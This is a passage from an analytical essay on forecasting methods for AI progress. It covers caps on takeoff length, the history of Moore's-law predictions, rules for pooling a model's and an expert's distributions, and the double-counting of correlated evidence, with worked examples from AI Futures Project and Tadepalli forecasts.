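| Advanced wafers at 2025 output | 8 times | doubling yearly | 2028 |
| Spending at 3% of world output | 3 times | 60% a year | 2028 |
| Data movement in one training run | 200 times | fivefold yearly | 2030 |
| AI at 10–30% of world electricity | 20–60 times | doubling yearly | 2029–2031 |
| Spending at 10% of world output | 10 times | 60% a year | 2031 |
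| Energy efficiency, current technology | 200 times | 40% a year | 2038 |
| Energy efficiency, Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 40% a year | 2070 |

Several limits with similar dates make an early constraint more likely than any one alone. If three independent limits each have a mean of 5 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest averages about 4.15. The actual limits aren't fully independent, though, because more money can buy both packaging plants and turbines.

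### Halstead's bounds on takeoff

Bounds can also apply to durations. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead capped the length of the takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, and he thought that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Each simulation therefore drew a maximum length, with equal probability, from two years, five years, ten years and infinity, and he shortened any longer takeoff to that maximum.

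He also applied a minimum of six months in 25% of the simulations. Real AI research has more steps and interacting stages than the model does, and some of them may have to happen one after another however much AI labor is available. If T is the model's takeoff length, M the maximum and m the minimum (zero in the other 75%), the adjusted length is

max(min(T, M), m).

Whatever the model's distribution, this rule cuts the probability of a takeoff longer than ten years by three quarters, longer than five years by half, and shorter than six months by a quarter. For example, if the model's takeoff lengths were log-normal with an invented median of two years and an invented log standard deviation of 1.2, the chance of more than five years would fall from 22% to 11%, more than ten years from 9% to 2%, and less than six months from 12% to 9%. The median would stay the same, but one run in eight would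 give a takeoff of exactly two years.

Halving the probability of a long takeoff is a mild adjustment for an outcome judged "quite unlikely", unless its probability in the model was already low. But censoring was the right operation. Slow algorithmic progress can delay the Automated Coder and lengthen the takeoff in the same run, so deleting the runs with long takeoffs would also have made the Automated Coder's date earlier for no good reason. Halstead set that date separately, by reweighting the simulations to match his own forecast.

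### The record of predicted limits

People have long predicted the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, published in 1995, Gordon Moore, who proposed the law, reviewed the past record and said he would leave the future to his audience. A 1997 column in the magazine Byte described 250-nanometer features as already pushing against a barrier in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, and reported that a growing number of commentators expected the cost of new factories to flatten the curve. The same year, according to the software company Spiria, Moore said that chips would reach atomic limits around 2017.

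By 2012 Intel was making chips at 22 nanometers, and Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Moore, foresaw possible trouble in about a decade. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked in The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Today's AI chips use processes labelled 3 to 5 nanometers.

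A forecaster who truncated at 250 nanometers in 1997 would have given zero probability to all the shrinking that followed. The predicted date of trouble has moved later since then, but by less than the time that has passed. The predicted trouble was 20 years away in 1997 and ten years away in 2012. In 2022 an industry roadmap, which Epoch AI cites, had shrinking leveling off around 2028, six years away. The date therefore slipped by 11 years in 25. If it kept slipping at that rate, shrinking would stop around 2033. But three predictions from different sources are very weak evidence, and people tend to collect the predictions that failed.

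People disagree about whether the limit has already taken effect. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* notes that progress has been slightly slower than predicted since about 2010, and that in 2022 Nvidia's chief executive considered the law dead while Intel's did not. A curve that levels off fits this history better than a hard stop.

Predictions of electricity shortages also have a poor record. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. EPRI currently puts data centers' share at 4–5%.

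Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, is the best example of a trend that hit a physical limit. For decades, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so engineers could run chips faster without overheating them. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* describes the end of Dennard scaling as the end of automatic gains in performance. The clock speed of high-end chips has been flat since the mid-2000s, which is largely why Epoch AI left it out of its GPU forecast.

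Extrapolating clock speeds from the 1990s would have produced badly wrong forecasts. Computing per dollar kept improving, though more slowly, because engineers put more cores on each chip and ran them in parallel. A forecaster in 2004 would therefore have done very well to cap clock speed, but would have been wrong to use the same physics to cap total performance.

A forecaster should apply a limit to the quantity it constrains, then ask what engineers could use instead. In Ostrovsky's example, the largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, and training a leading model could require 10 by the end of the decade. That capacity limits what one plant can supply to a single site, but companies could train a model across several data centers connected by fiber-optic cable.

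## Pooling a model's distribution with an expert's

Widening factors and limits each modify a single distribution, but a forecaster sometimes has two for the same quantity, one from a model and one from an expert. A pooling rule combines them into the single distribution that a simulation needs to draw from. The common rules usually produce similar results in the middle of the combined distribution but can produce very different tails.

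### Three rules and their formulas

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two densities, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one. The linear pool is their weighted average:

f(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x).

This is the same formula as a mixture of fitting windows, with sources in place of windows.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean:

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ ÷ C,

where C rescales the total probability to one. If both inputs are normal, the result is normal too. Its precision is w₁/s₁² + w₂/s₂², and its center is the average of the two centers, weighted by those two terms.

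The third rule averages quantiles. If Q₁(p) is the value that the quantity stays below with probability p according to the first source, then

Q(p) = w₁·Q₁(p) + w₂·Q₂(p).

Each percentile of the pooled distribution, such as the median, is the average of the model's and the expert's values for that percentile. If both distributions are normal, this is equivalent to averaging their means and their standard deviations.

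In the running example, the fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months with a log standard deviation of 0.295. Suppose an expert expects 16 months with a log standard deviation of 0.4, and each source gets half the weight. The last row of the table shows the ordinary Bayesian update for comparison.

| Rule | Median | Log standard deviation | 95% interval, months | Chance of more than two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
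| Linear pool | 11.0 months | 0.48 | 5.1 to 31 | 8% |
| Averaged quantiles (log scale) | 11.6 months | 0.35 | 5.9 to 23 | 2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10.5 months | 0.34 | 5.5 to 20 | 0.7% |
| Multiplied as independent evidence | 10.5 months | 0.24 | 6.6 to 17 | 0.03% |

The medians are about a month apart, but the chance of a halving time above two years varies by a factor of 300.

Each spread depends on a different assumption about how the sources relate. The linear pool's spread is 0.48, on the assumption that one source is right and nobody knows which. This is wider than either source's own spread because it includes the gap between their centers. Multiplying the densities, as in a Bayesian update, gives 0.24 because it treats the fit and the expert as independent evidence. The logarithmic pool's spread is 0.34, on the assumption that the two together carry only as much information as one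 average source. This pool is the Bayesian update with both precisions halved, which keeps the same center and makes the spread √2 times larger. Averaging quantiles treats the two distributions as imperfect versions of a single reasonable one, with errors in center and width that partly cancel.

If the expert agreed with the model on 8.4 months and a log standard deviation of 0.295, all three pools would return that same distribution, while multiplying the two distributions would narrow the log standard deviation to 0.21. So a forecaster who thinks agreement should raise confidence can't use any of the pools with weights that add up to one. In a logarithmic pool, the weights can add up to more than one, and how much more depends on how much the two sources rely on the same data.

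### Vetoes and changes of scale

The linear pool sets the probability of any event to the weighted average of the sources' probabilities. With equal weights, the expert's 16% chance of a halving time above two years and the fit's 0.02% average to 8%. This property makes a linear pool easy to check, and no other rule has it for every event.

With the logarithmic pool, either source can rule out an outcome, because the pooled density is zero wherever either source's density is zero. If someone has truncated the model's distribution at a physical limit, the pool therefore gives no probability to values beyond that limit, whatever the expert believed. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. The expert gives a 2% chance to a halving time above three years, and the fit gives less than one in a million. The linear pool makes this about 1%, and the logarithmic pool about 1 in 8,000.

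That would be reasonable if the fit rested on strong evidence against slow progress, but its thin tail comes mostly from the choice of a log-normal and from a standard error that leaves out several kinds of mistake. Widening the fit's spread by a factor of 1.5 before pooling raises the logarithmic pool's chance of a halving time above two years from 0.7% to 5%. The linear pool's figure stays at about 8%. Anyone who uses a logarithmic pool should therefore correct the tails of each input first.

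The choice of pool makes a large difference for the three Automated Coder forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, which have 90th percentiles from 2030 to 2070. Interpolating between the published percentiles and pooling with equal weights puts the 90th percentile at about 2047 under the linear pool and about 2034 under the logarithmic pool. Kokotajlo's distribution has so little probability after the early 2030s that the logarithmic pool gives late dates very little, even though the other two forecasts give them substantial probability.

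Averaging the three 90th percentiles directly gives 2050, while averaging the logarithms of the waiting times gives about 2042, because the result of averaging quantiles depends on the scale. In the running example, the pooled median is 12.2 months if the forecaster averages months, 11.6 if they average logarithms, and 11.0 if they average growth rates. The linear and logarithmic pools each give the same answer on every scale. Averaging quantiles is still convenient when forecasters publish only a few percentiles, as AI forecasters usually do, but whoever averages them has to state the scale along with the result.

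### Why linear pools come out too wide

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall inside their 90% ranges 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that linear pooling tends to increase the spread of forecasts. It builds on Stephen Hora's 2004 proof that mixing two different calibrated density forecasts always produces an uncalibrated one.

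A linear pool of two calibrated forecasters' distributions is too wide if the two sometimes differ. Over many forecasts, the percentiles at which outcomes fall in a calibrated forecaster's distributions are spread evenly between zero and one, so their variance is 1/12. An outcome's percentile in the linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the two inputs. Because those percentiles sometimes differ, their average has a variance below 1/12, and outcomes land near the middle of the pooled distribution too often.

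Suppose the logarithm of the halving time differs from a well-known average by the sum of three independent amounts, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The modeler learns one amount from the data, the expert knows another, and nobody knows the third. Each issues a calibrated forecast with a standard deviation of 0.42. With equal weights, the linear pool's 90% interval contains the true value about 96% of the time. The logarithmic pool's interval contains it 94% of the time, which is only a little closer to 90%.

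Pooling can also put the center in the wrong place, which is a worse problem than excess width. Suppose that both clues point to slower progress, each by 0.3 log units. Someone who knew both would add them and expect a halving time 0.6 log units above the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. Both pools are centered at 0.3, the same value each source gave alone, because pooling combines the sources' distributions without using the separate clues behind them.

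For this reason Gneiting and Ranjan describe combining the underlying information, rather than the distributions, as the theoretically best strategy. They accept that this is rarely possible, and cite earlier work that lists obstacles including company confidentiality and experts being unable to say what their intuitions are based on. Both obstacles apply to AI forecasting, where some forecasters have private information from inside the companies. But when a modeler and an expert can talk, an hour spent discussing why one says 8 months and the other 16 would probably help more than any choice of formula.

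The linear pool has still done well in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan's explanation is that real forecasts are often too narrow, so a rule that adds width helps. Fitted AI trends have this problem, but the width the pool adds depends on how much the sources disagree, which has little to do with how overconfident they are. Two overconfident sources with the same center get no widening. It makes more sense to widen each input to correct its own overconfidence and then pool them.

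Gneiting and Ranjan also study rules that can correct the pooled distribution's width. One rescales the spread of each input before mixing them, and another passes the pooled cumulative probabilities through a flexible curve. Both have extra parameters that must be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes. The paper's examples are daily maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and returns on the S&P 500 stock index, which both provide frequent new outcomes. The Automated Coder will arrive at most once, so forecasters have no past arrivals from which to estimate the parameters. They can borrow parameters from other fields, with the same drawbacks as borrowing a widening factor.

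### Pooling before or after new data

Suppose a new study measures the halving time at 6 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. The forecaster can update the model's and the expert's distributions separately and then pool them, or pool them first and update the result. With a logarithmic pool, both orders give the same distribution, with a median of 7.7 months. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. It holds because updating multiplies both densities by the same likelihood, and when the weights add up to one, that likelihood factors out of the geometric mean with an exponent of one.

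With a linear pool, the order of updating and pooling does matter. If the forecaster updates each source first and then pools them with equal weights, the median is 7.8 months. If the forecaster pools first, Bayes' rule also changes the weights, because the fit predicted the new measurement much better than the expert did. The fit's weight rises from 50% to 86%, and the median is 7.3 months.

Averaged quantiles give slightly different results in the two orders as well, and there are no updated weights to explain the difference.

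I would not call the linear pool's behavior here a defect, because new evidence should change the weights if they are probabilities that each source is right. Keeping the old weights after seeing the evidence would be a mistake, and it is easy to make when one person maintains the model, another interviews the expert, and the weights are in a spreadsheet from last year.

### Bayesian melding

So far both sources have described the same input, but an expert often has an opinion about the model's output instead, such as the date of a milestone. The model's inputs and equations already imply a distribution for that output, so it now has two. In 2000 the statisticians David Poole and Adrian Raftery proposed Bayesian melding, which combines the two distributions with a logarithmic pool and then uses the result to revise the distributions of the inputs.

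In a Monte Carlo model, the steps are:

1. Draw the inputs, run the model many times, and estimate the density g of the output.
2. Write down the expert's density e for the same output.
3. Give each run the weight (e/g)^w, evaluated at that run's output, where w is the expert's share of the pool.
4. Use the weighted runs for every later calculation.

Suppose a milestone needs a median of 10 halvings (log standard deviation 0.3), and each halving takes a median of 8.4 months (log standard deviation 0.295). The model then implies a median wait of 7 years (log standard deviation 0.42). An expert who has not seen the model gives a median of 10 years (log standard deviation 0.5). With w set to one half, a run with a 15-year wait gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a 5-year wait, and the melded distribution has a median of 8.1 years (log standard deviation 0.46).

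The inputs also change. The median halving time rises from 8.4 to 9.0 months, and the median number of halvings from 10 to 10.8. They share the change almost equally because they were almost equally uncertain. If one had been known precisely, nearly all the change would have gone to the other. Updating the inputs is the main advantage of this method over adjusting the output by hand, which leaves a forecast of 8 years with inputs that imply 7. Any other result that depends on those inputs would then still reflect their old values.

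When Halstead reweighted his simulations to match his own Automated Coder forecast, he was in effect melding with w equal to one. By his published figures, this multiplied the average weight of runs with an Automated Coder before January 2030 by about 0.86, and roughly doubled that of runs with one after January 2035. Giving the expert's distribution full weight would usually discard the model's distribution for the date. It was appropriate here because Halstead had started his forecast from the model's output, so pooling the two would have counted the model twice.

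Melding also has the veto property, so a date that none of the model's runs produce gets zero probability even if the expert thinks it likely, because reweighting can't create new runs. If the expert favors dates that only a few runs produce, those runs will dominate the result, so a forecaster should check the largest weights before trusting any percentile.

### The pooled efficiency rate in Tadepalli's paper

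For the October 2026 model, Tadepalli needed a single distribution for efficiency progress, the yearly growth in the research work that AI can do with a fixed amount of computation. Faster efficiency progress makes self-sustaining acceleration more likely in the model. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together, so how the paper pools its four estimates of this rate matters a good deal.

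| Estimate | Rate, log units a year | Log standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1/6 |

The price estimate gets half the weight because the paper's model requires an estimate for running AI models rather than training them, and this is the only one of the four that provides it. It measures how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. But it covers a small group of open models over a year and a half. The other three cover about a decade and measure computation directly, so Tadepalli uses them as a check.

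The 0.09 is the outlier. It comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The remaining changes gave a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years.

Tadepalli averages the four rates to get 0.92 and the four log standard deviations to get 0.40, then draws from a single log-normal with that center and spread. Tadepalli calls this a linear pool, but it differs from the linear pool of probability theory. It is close to averaging quantiles, except that it averages the centers as plain rates and the spreads on the log scale. The pooled spread leaves out the disagreement between sources, so at 0.40 it is smaller than the 0.45 of the estimate with half the weight.

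The paper does not compare its distribution with the alternatives, but its published rates and intervals are enough to calculate those alternatives. The table uses Tadepalli's weights throughout and a log-normal distribution for each source. Efficiency has to grow faster than research inputs, which grow at 0.86 a year in the baseline.

| Method | Median rate | 95% interval | Chance above 0.86 | Chance below 0.2 |
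|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's averaging | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.0 | 57% | under 0.01% |
| True mixture | 0.96 | 0.07 to 2.5 | 58% | 17% |
| Averaged quantiles (log scale) | 0.71 | 0.32 to 1.6 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.54 | 0.26 to 1.1 | 11% | 0.4% |

Replacing the averaged log-normal with a true mixture barely changes the answer to the paper's main question. The mixture puts one sixth of its probability near 0.09, where efficiency can't keep up, but averaging with that low estimate no longer reduces the others. These two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck. With equal weights on the four sources, Tadepalli's averaging would give 41% and the mixture 50%.

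Tadepalli stresses that estimates of this rate of progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources, yet the paper's log-normal gives a probability of about three in a billion to a rate as low as 0.09, which is one of the paper's four inputs. The mixture has a log standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with 0.40 for the log-normal. It has one peak near 0.09 and another near 1, with only about 1% of its probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

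Tadepalli calculates that, at the baseline, a policymaker could rule out self-sustaining acceleration by lowering the return to efficiency research by about 6%. Under the mixture, however, there is a one-in-six chance that efficiency falls so far short that no policy is needed, and otherwise the required cut is probably larger than 6%.

Tadepalli rejects the logarithmic pool because it weights each source by its precision as well as its stated weight, and the precision of the 0.09 estimate is borrowed from another study. In the calculation, the logarithmic pool raises that estimate's influence on the center from 17% to 27%, which is the main reason the chance of fast enough progress falls to 11%. Rejecting this pool was sensible, but the stated reason doesn't favor averaging over a true mixture, because the mixture also keeps the weights at their chosen values.

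It's less clear that the 0.09 belongs in the pool. A mixture treats its components as rival answers to one question, but the 0.09 is a gain measured with scale effects removed, so it may be the correct answer to a different question. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights gives about a 70% chance of fast enough progress under both averaging and mixing. So for the headline question, whether to include a source matters much more than whether to average or mix.

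### The August 2026 mixture of three methods

In its August update, the AI Futures Project runs its model separately with three ways of setting the capability an Automated Coder requires, then combines the results in a weighted mixture, which is a true linear pool. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each chose their own weights. The coding-speedup method gets the most weight, ahead of the methods based on time horizons and company revenue.

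The speedup method starts from how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. A simple version assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speedup is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder arrives at a speedup of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

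The starting value of 2 is itself an informal pool. Kokotajlo drew on a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 and probably understated it, a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole, and an Anthropic staff survey with a geometric mean of 4. If we take the middle of METR's range, the geometric mean of the three is almost exactly 2, though he doesn't describe using a formula. However, he extrapolates the speedup's excess over 1, and the geometric mean of the three excesses corresponds to a speedup of 1.6. Starting from 1.6 would delay the Automated Coder by a little over three months.

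In the full model, the current speedup and its doubling time determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as capability rises, and therefore the required capability. The revenue method instead fits the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to a capability index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

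Revenue had influenced the group's forecasts before it entered the mixture. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the leading companies' revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight in their all-things-considered views but left it out of the model because revenue trends change often and the right threshold was unclear. Adding revenue to the mixture in August made its weight explicit, which seems an improvement even though the doubts about the threshold remain.

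The group favors extrapolating the speedup because it has a clearer idea of the speedup an Automated Coder would bring than of its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and because it expects the speedup to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute. Time horizons are easier to measure, though. Revenue is the least direct indicator of coding ability, and it also depends on profit margins and on how much computation companies devote to serving customers.

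Because Kokotajlo's three dates were so close, his mixture was hardly wider than its parts. A linear pool doesn't add precision when its components agree, so he narrowed the result by hand. He also moved it a month earlier because of a fourth method, not in the mixture, which compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Narrowing a linear pool is defensible when its components are calibrated and at least partly independent. It was risky here, as METR's surprising November report soon showed.

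### Choosing and defending the weights

In a linear pool, the weight on a source should be the probability that it describes the quantity correctly. Being easy to measure or direct can make a source more likely to be correct, but doesn't justify more weight on its own. For example, a time horizon is easier to measure than a coding speedup but may still be the wrong thing to extrapolate. In a logarithmic pool, the weight is a share of the evidence, which is harder to elicit because people have no experience betting on it.

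Past accuracy would be the best guide to the weights, but none of the three methods for dating the Automated Coder has a resolved forecast of that milestone. Intermediate observations help somewhat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the speedup, time horizons and revenue methods weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, and that the observed acceleration had a probability of 4%, 1% and 1% under the three methods. Bayes' rule changes the weights to 86%, 9% and 5%. A forecaster who filters the simulated runs of a mixture makes this change without noticing, because the speedup method's runs survive the filter more often. They should report the new weights, since the old ones no longer describe the forecast.

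When there is no record, equal weights are a common default, but they depend on how the forecaster counts the sources. With three regressions on the same data and one expert, equal weights would give the data 75% of the total. Tadepalli's choice of one weight of one half and three of one sixth each partly avoids this by setting the weight of the training-based estimates as a group.

The linear pool at least makes it easy to see how much the weights matter. Its probability for any event lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in the separate distributions. In the running example, the chance of a halving time above two years lies between 0.02% and 16%, and moving ten percentage points of weight from the model to the expert raises it by about 1.6 percentage points. A reader who has the separate distributions can calculate these figures without asking the forecaster.

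The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to adjustments that nobody described as pooling. In August, Halstead cut the model's chances of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. If his figures were a linear pool of the model's distribution and another one, the model's weight could be at most 86%, because a higher weight would require the other distribution to have a negative probability for 2030. If the model's weight were 80%, the other distribution would have a 20% chance by 2030 and about 40% by 2035. Anyone deciding whether to accept his adjustment can ask whether his reasons for expecting later dates deserve a fifth of the weight, and whether, if those reasons are right, there would still be a 60% chance of no Automated Coder by 2035.

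## Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior does not already contain the data. This is hard to arrange in AI forecasting, because almost anyone qualified to judge how fast AI is improving has seen the published trends. If a modeler asks such a person for a prior and then updates it on one of those trends, the modeler counts that trend twice.

In the running example, a forecaster who expects a halving time of 16 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.4, should move to 10.5 months after seeing the fit. Suppose the forecaster has already made this update privately, and a modeler then records 10.5 months as the prior and updates it on the fit again.

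| Uses of the fit | Median halving time | 95% interval, months | Chance of more than 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 7.3 to 35 | 50% |
| One | 10.5 months | 6.6 to 16.8 | 4% |
| Two | 9.6 months | 6.7 to 13.9 | 0.3% |

Using the evidence a second time adds no information, so the resulting interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. If the distribution after one use is right, the interval after two contains the true value only 85% of the time, and in about four in five of the misses the true value falls on the slow side of the interval. The 9.6-month figure would be correct if a second team had collected its own 231 models and also estimated 8.4 months.

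Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the mistake with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't, so one positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second, independent positive would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test tends to give a false positive whenever the first one does, the probability is lower than that. If the second test always repeats the first result, the probability stays at about 1%.

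A modeler can also count a shared prior twice. Suppose two analysts start from the same prior of 16 months, study separate datasets, each find 8.4 months and each report 10.5. Multiplying their distributions gives 10.5 months again, with an interval of 7.6 to 14.6. The correct estimate is 9.6 months, which comes from counting the prior once and including both datasets.

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale the result. This rule works well when the expert has separate evidence, but applying it to an expert who has studied the same trend counts that evidence twice.

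### What correlated sources are worth

Sources more often share some of their evidence than all of it. If k equally accurate sources have errors with correlation r between every pair, and each error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent sources has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows that the correlated sources are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

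independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth about 1.4. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such sources would be worth less than 1.7. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who describe the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

| Correlation of errors | Three sources are worth | Ten sources are worth | Upper limit |
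|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

High correlations between forecasters' errors are normal among professionals. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured them in a quarterly survey of US forecasters that began in 1968. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were. For inflation one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters cut the expected squared error by about a third, and going from five to 15 cut it by only another six percentage points. They also proved that the formula holds for randomly chosen groups even when some pairs are more correlated than others, as long as r is the average covariance divided by the average variance.

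The r in the formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which differs from the correlation between their forecasts. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, yet have no errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) lists correlations between experts from 0.60, among *Time* magazine staff estimating advertising sales, to 0.97, in sports forecasting. Some of that agreement arises because the experts' forecasts are all close to the truth.

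In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the same clues and adds some personal error, so experts who reason differently still reach similar opinions. Suppose two clues have a correlation of 0.5, and one expert gives them weights of two thirds and one third while another reverses the weights. Without personal error, the experts' opinions would have a correlation of 0.93, or 0.8 if the clues were uncorrelated.

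When the sources are not equally accurate, the correlation also changes how much weight each deserves. If the expert has log standard deviation s₀ and the fit s₁, the expert's best weight is

(s₁² − r·s₀·s₁) / (s₀² + s₁² − 2r·s₀·s₁).

The table applies this to an expert at 16 months and the fit at 8.4.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the expert | Median | 95% interval, months |
|---|---|---|---|
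| 0 | 35% | 10.5 months | 6.6 to 16.8 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 10.1 months | 6.0 to 17.2 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 9.3 months | 5.2 to 16.4 |
| 0.9 | −55% | 5.9 months | 3.4 to 10.1 |

The expert's negative weight makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.9, the two sources nearly always err in the same direction and the expert errs by more. An expert estimate far above the fit is therefore a sign that both are too high. But this conclusion depends on the 0.9, and nobody knows the actual correlation for AI forecasts, so it is safer not to let the expert's weight fall below zero. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a general model of this kind and found the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

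### Overlapping samples

It is often easier to think about shared data than about a correlation. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considered two investigators who report only their averages and know how many observations they have in common, but not which ones. With samples of n₁ and n₂ and an overlap of m, their averages together are worth

n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ − 2m) / (n₁n₂ − m²)

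separate observations. Samples of 30 and 40 with ten in common are worth 54.5. Simple addition would give 70, and the number of distinct observations is 60. The missing 5.5 are the price of not knowing which observations overlap.

Each average gets a weight proportional to the number of observations that only its investigator has, here 20 and 30. If one sample lies entirely inside the other, its average gets no weight. Likewise, the fit gets no weight if the expert has already taken it fully into account. In that case, using precision in place of sample size, the expert has 17.7, which includes all of the fit's 11.5, and the best combined forecast is the expert's own 10.5 months.

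Clemen (1987), in a later paper also called *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. This is harder with real experts than with Zeckhauser's investigators, because real experts can rarely say how much of their opinion comes from a particular chart.

In her January 2026 forecast of time horizons, Cotra took her starting figure from the trend in METR's data, and her reason for raising it to 24 hours also came from METR's data. A modeler who used her 24-hour figure as a prior and then updated on METR's 2019–2025 series would count that series twice. The modeler could still update on METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, which came after her forecast.

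### Agreement between methods in August 2026

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods in the August mixture, based on coding speedups, company revenue and time horizons, "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be somewhat more confident.

The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, to avoid favoring their existing views. But the AI Futures Project notes that Lifland had seen the results of the simplified speedup model before setting his own speedup parameters. His parameters were therefore less independent of the results, and agreement between the methods is weaker evidence in his case than in Kokotajlo's.

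All three methods also use the same model, in which simulated growth in computing power, staff and research automation determines when AI reaches the required capability. If the model underestimates that growth, all three dates will be too late. The methods also share data, since Kokotajlo's inputs for revenue and coding speedups both rely on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The time-horizon method has another weakness as evidence, because its date depends heavily on how much the forecaster assumes horizon growth will speed up. When its date is close to those from the other methods, the agreement mostly reflects that assumption.

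Some independence remains. Staff surveys, revenue figures and benchmark tasks have different measurement errors, and a biased survey does not change a company's income. It is also fairly hard to get a desired date from the speedup method by adjusting its threshold. With Kokotajlo's other medians, requiring a speedup of 10 instead of 40 moves the date by only 11 months. The three dates could also have disagreed, and he would then have known that something was wrong.

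Using several methods is generally good practice. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that accuracy can improve from averaging several assessments by one person or averaging assessments by several people, with diminishing returns to both. Their experts assessed correlations rather than dates.

A correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between the three methods' errors seems reasonable. The errors of different economists using their own methods are correlated in roughly that range, and one person's three guesses inside one model are unlikely to be less correlated. At those values the three methods are worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones, so combining them should shrink the log standard deviation by 7% to 14%, compared with 42% if they were independent.

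Close agreement between methods could justify a little more confidence, because it suggests that each method's separate error is small, but it doesn't show how large their shared error is. Suppose each method's date has a shared error with a log standard deviation of 0.5 and a separate error of 0.4, for a total of 0.64. Averaging three methods reduces the total to 0.55. If their agreement shows that the separate errors are only 0.1, the average's total error falls to 0.50, and adding more methods with the same shared error would hardly reduce it further.

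### A fourth method and a second forecaster

Kokotajlo also saw an "interesting convergence" with a fourth method, which compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. But he and Lifland helped write the scenario, its original date drew on METR's time horizons, and one measure they compare is how much AI speeds up software research.

The pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when averaging by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions. The scenario allows 21 months from spring 2025 to the Automated Coder, so a pace of 58% to 84% puts the date between about May 2027 and April 2028. Some convergence with the other methods is not surprising when the range is this wide.

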